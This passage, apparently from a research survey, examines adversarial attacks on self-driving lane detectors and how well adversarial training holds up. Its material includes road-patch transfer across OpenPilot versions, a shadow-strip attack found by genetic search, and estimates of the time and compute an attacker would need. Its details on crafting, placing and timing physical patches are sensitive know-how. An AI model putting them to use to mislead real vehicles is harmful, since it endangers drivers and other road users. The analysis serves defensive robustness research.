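DDC-AT gave practically no protection. The newer training did protect the network, but at the largest bound, testing with CosPGD alone would have made it look twice as robust as it was. A lane-detector test that uses only one attack could be wrong by a similar margin.

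Croce and colleagues started the attack with twice the permitted change, then reduced the limit to one and a half times and finally to the real bound. With the same total number of steps, this generally beat both restarting from several random points and a single long run. A tester could try the same with road patches by starting with a patch larger or brighter than the test allows and gradually reducing it to the permitted size or brightness.

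The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. Starting from an ordinary pretrained network, 50 epochs of training on two-step attacks left 2.6% of pixels correct at a bound of 4, while training on five-step attacks left 86.7% correct. Two-step training reached 86.5% after 300 epochs. Bond and Lingg trained their lane detector on single-step attacks for 140 epochs or fewer, so their detector would be worth testing again with attacks that use the newer losses.

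A larger study, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024), soon lowered the estimates further by running a combination of ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained networks. Networks trained on half clean and half attacked images had no robustness. On the Cityscapes street scenes, one of them labelled 92.5% of pixels correctly without an attack and 0.03% under attack. For the same type of network, training only on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to as much as 69.8% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 83.3%.

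This is a concern for patch training, which often keeps half of the images clean to protect ordinary accuracy. The model trained this way in *IPG* failed against new patches. But the image classifiers that Rao and colleagues trained on half-clean batches kept some resistance to new patches, so the mixture can't fully explain the failure. Developers of lane detectors should compare several proportions of clean images, testing each against newly optimised patches.

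Halmosi and colleagues also found that the networks from Croce and colleagues protected large objects at the expense of small ones. Pixel accuracy hides this, especially for lane lines, which take up so little of the image. If lines make up 2% of an image, a network that labels every pixel as bare road is still 98% accurate. Tests of hardened lane detectors need to measure accuracy on the lines themselves or, better, the car's lateral deviation.

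Attacks have continued to improve. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that brought together published results, concluded that training can give segmentation networks some robustness but that a significant gap remains. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that first changes the pixels the network is least confident about and then spreads to the more confident ones. The paper reports that this attack makes better training material than earlier ones and is also stronger, so a detector that passed a test in 2024 would need to be tested again.

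### Attackers without the new weights

Some attackers will not have the hardened network. Sato and colleagues assume that an attacker can buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer its software. This takes time and skill, and an update may change the weights again.

An old patch can still be dangerous after the detector changes. Sato and colleagues optimised dirty road patches separately for the lane detectors in three versions of OpenPilot, and these succeeded in 90 to 100% of scenarios. When they used a patch made for one version on the other two, it succeeded in 63% of cases on average. The networks differed in size, from 1.6 million weights in 49 layers in the oldest to 4.2 million in 124 layers in the largest, and in how they carried over information from earlier frames.

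None of these versions was trained against patches, so the drop from about 97% to 63% came only from switching to another network. That drop is a useful baseline for static tests. If old patches still succeed in 63% of cases after hardening, the hardening has achieved no more than an ordinary software update might have.

An attacker without access to the network can also train a similar detector, if the carmaker has published its training method, and optimise the patch against that. Optimising one patch against several networks at once may also help, since a patch that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead another. Sato and colleagues made each of their patches for a single version, so transfer can probably achieve more than 63%.

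Defenders could respond by keeping the deployed network unpredictable. *AdROD*, a defence for object detectors, uses random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different detectors for each camera frame. Each detector receives a differently scrambled copy of the image, and the system combines their results. AdROD trains only on clean images. The attacker may know everything except the random numbers.

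Patches made for the undefended detector hid stop signs from it in 72.8% of cases and from the defended system in 19.5%. The best new attack raised success against the defended system to 25.7%, which gives an *R* of about 12%. This attack optimised each patch against the original detector plus several generated ones, but with ten generated detectors instead of two, success against the original detector fell to 22.2%. Patches that succeed far more often against that detector exist, so the optimisation was failing to find them. By the standards of Tramèr and colleagues, the defence needs testing against a better attack before anyone relies on the 12%.

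The approach would also need redesigning for lanes, because it recovers real objects that a patch has hidden but does nothing against false objects that a patch creates, such as a false lane line. Running all ten detectors continuously cut the speed to 5.4 frames per second on an in-car computer. A mode that needs less computation starts them only after a tracked object suddenly disappears, but a lane line that gradually bends would not trigger it.

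### Attackers who change the kind of pattern

An attacker may not need to optimise against the hardened network if its training covered only one kind of pattern. *AdROD* includes tests of a detector adversarially trained on stop-sign patches. The table shows how often patches hid different objects. Each object's range covers two to four types of patch, all made for the undefended detector.

| Target | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches |
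|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 38–85% | 9–19% |
| Traffic lights | 44–73% | 23–48% |
| Cars | 87–91% | 50–61% |
| People | 59–69% | 65–68% |

The training carried over partly to traffic lights and cars, and not at all to people. These tests used static patches, and the study re-optimised patches only against its own defence. Even the good results on stop signs may therefore not hold against new patches optimised against the trained detector.

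For a lane detector, the equivalent would be training it on dirt and then attacking it with a false line. The sunlight attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* is a good example. Sunlight passes through two rectangular holes in a canopy beside the road and forms strips with straight edges that can be as bright as paint, while the dirt has to stay darker than the lane lines.

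The search adjusts only a strip's length, width, angle and sideways distance from the real line. A genetic algorithm tries many combinations, keeps the best, and recombines and varies them. It scores each combination by the share of the strip's pixels that the detector labels as lane line, so the attacker needs the detector's output but not its weights or gradients. The researchers ran the search on three networks with different designs, CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet, and found a range of strips that misled all three. In simulations with OpenPilot, the attack made the car miss a left turn or drive into oncoming traffic in up to 100% of runs.

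Masking gradients would not stop this search, and repeating it on a hardened detector would take little compute. Ten settings for each of the four numbers give only 10,000 combinations, so an attacker could try them all. At 100 images per second, that takes less than two minutes for a single scene.

The sun does limit the attacker. For a canopy of length *L* at height *h*, pointing in direction θ, the shadow on the ground has the length

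$$\frac{h}{\tan(\text{altitude})}+L\cos(\text{azimuth}-\theta),$$

where altitude and azimuth are the sun's height and compass direction. With the sun directly in line, a 5-metre canopy 10 metres up casts a shadow of 15 metres when the sun is at 45 degrees and about 62 metres when it is at 10 degrees. The strips move as the sun does, so the attack works at certain hours and best beside roads that run north to south.

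The paper attributes the failure to shadow-removal steps that treat bright areas inside a shadow as unshadowed road. The failure may instead occur simply because a bright, straight strip looks like a lane line. In either case, training on dirt gives a detector no practice in rejecting such strips. No one appears to have published a test of this search against a lane detector after adversarial training, with dirt or with anything else.

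### Whether hardening raises the attacker's costs

Hardening can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker eventually succeeds. The new patch may have to be larger, brighter or more carefully placed, which takes the attacker more time and makes discovery more likely.

The clearest evidence that hardening can make attacks harder comes from segmentation networks. In tests by Croce and colleagues, a change of 1 brightness level left the ordinary network with 4.9% of its pixels correct. The hardened network still had 28.1% correct after a change of 12 levels, so an attacker would need more than twelve times the change to do the same damage. Those attacks made faint changes across the whole image. In *IPG*, which tested patches, hardening made the attack hardly any more difficult, as a new patch of the same size worked almost as well as one had before.

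Patch size matters because someone has to lay the patch on the road. Sato and colleagues divided the full 5.4 by 36 metre area into 15 pieces and measured how the attack's success against undefended OpenPilot changed when the attacker could use fewer pieces.

| Pieces | Attack succeeds | Average time to success | Time for two people to lay them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 0.89 s | 75–150 s |
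| 12 | 98.8% | 0.94 s | 60–120 s |
| 8 | 93.8% | 1.28 s | 40–80 s |
| 6 | 76.3% | 1.63 s | 30–60 s |

The last column multiplies the number of pieces by their estimate of 5 to 10 seconds per piece. If hardening meant that an attacker needed 15 pieces instead of 6 for the same effect, two people would have to spend up to two and a half minutes on the road instead of up to one minute. The extra time would be a real obstacle on a busy highway but a small one at night, especially since they could lay the pieces on different occasions. A patch that takes longer to work also gives the driver more time to react, though even 1.63 seconds is below the average reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

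Forcing attackers to use a more visible patch may not deter them much, because going from a faint dirt pattern to the densest one would alert few additional drivers. Sato and colleagues showed 100 people with driving experience a series of images of the road ahead and asked at each whether they would take over the steering. With the densest pattern, fewer than 20% said they would take over at 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, when there was still time to react. For the two fainter patterns the figure was below 15%, about the same as for a plain, clean road patch. The participants saw still images of one local road and had no reason to suspect an attack. Results could differ for a much brighter pattern or for drivers who knew about such patches.

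Nobody appears to have measured how much larger or brighter a road patch must be to defeat a hardened lane detector. The experiment would take little compute. Testing four patch lengths in 80 scenarios on an original and a hardened detector requires 640 patches. If each patch is optimised for 200 iterations over 50 frames, the total is 6.4 million gradient passes, or about 18 hours at 100 passes per second. Trying five starting patterns for every patch would increase this to just under four days.
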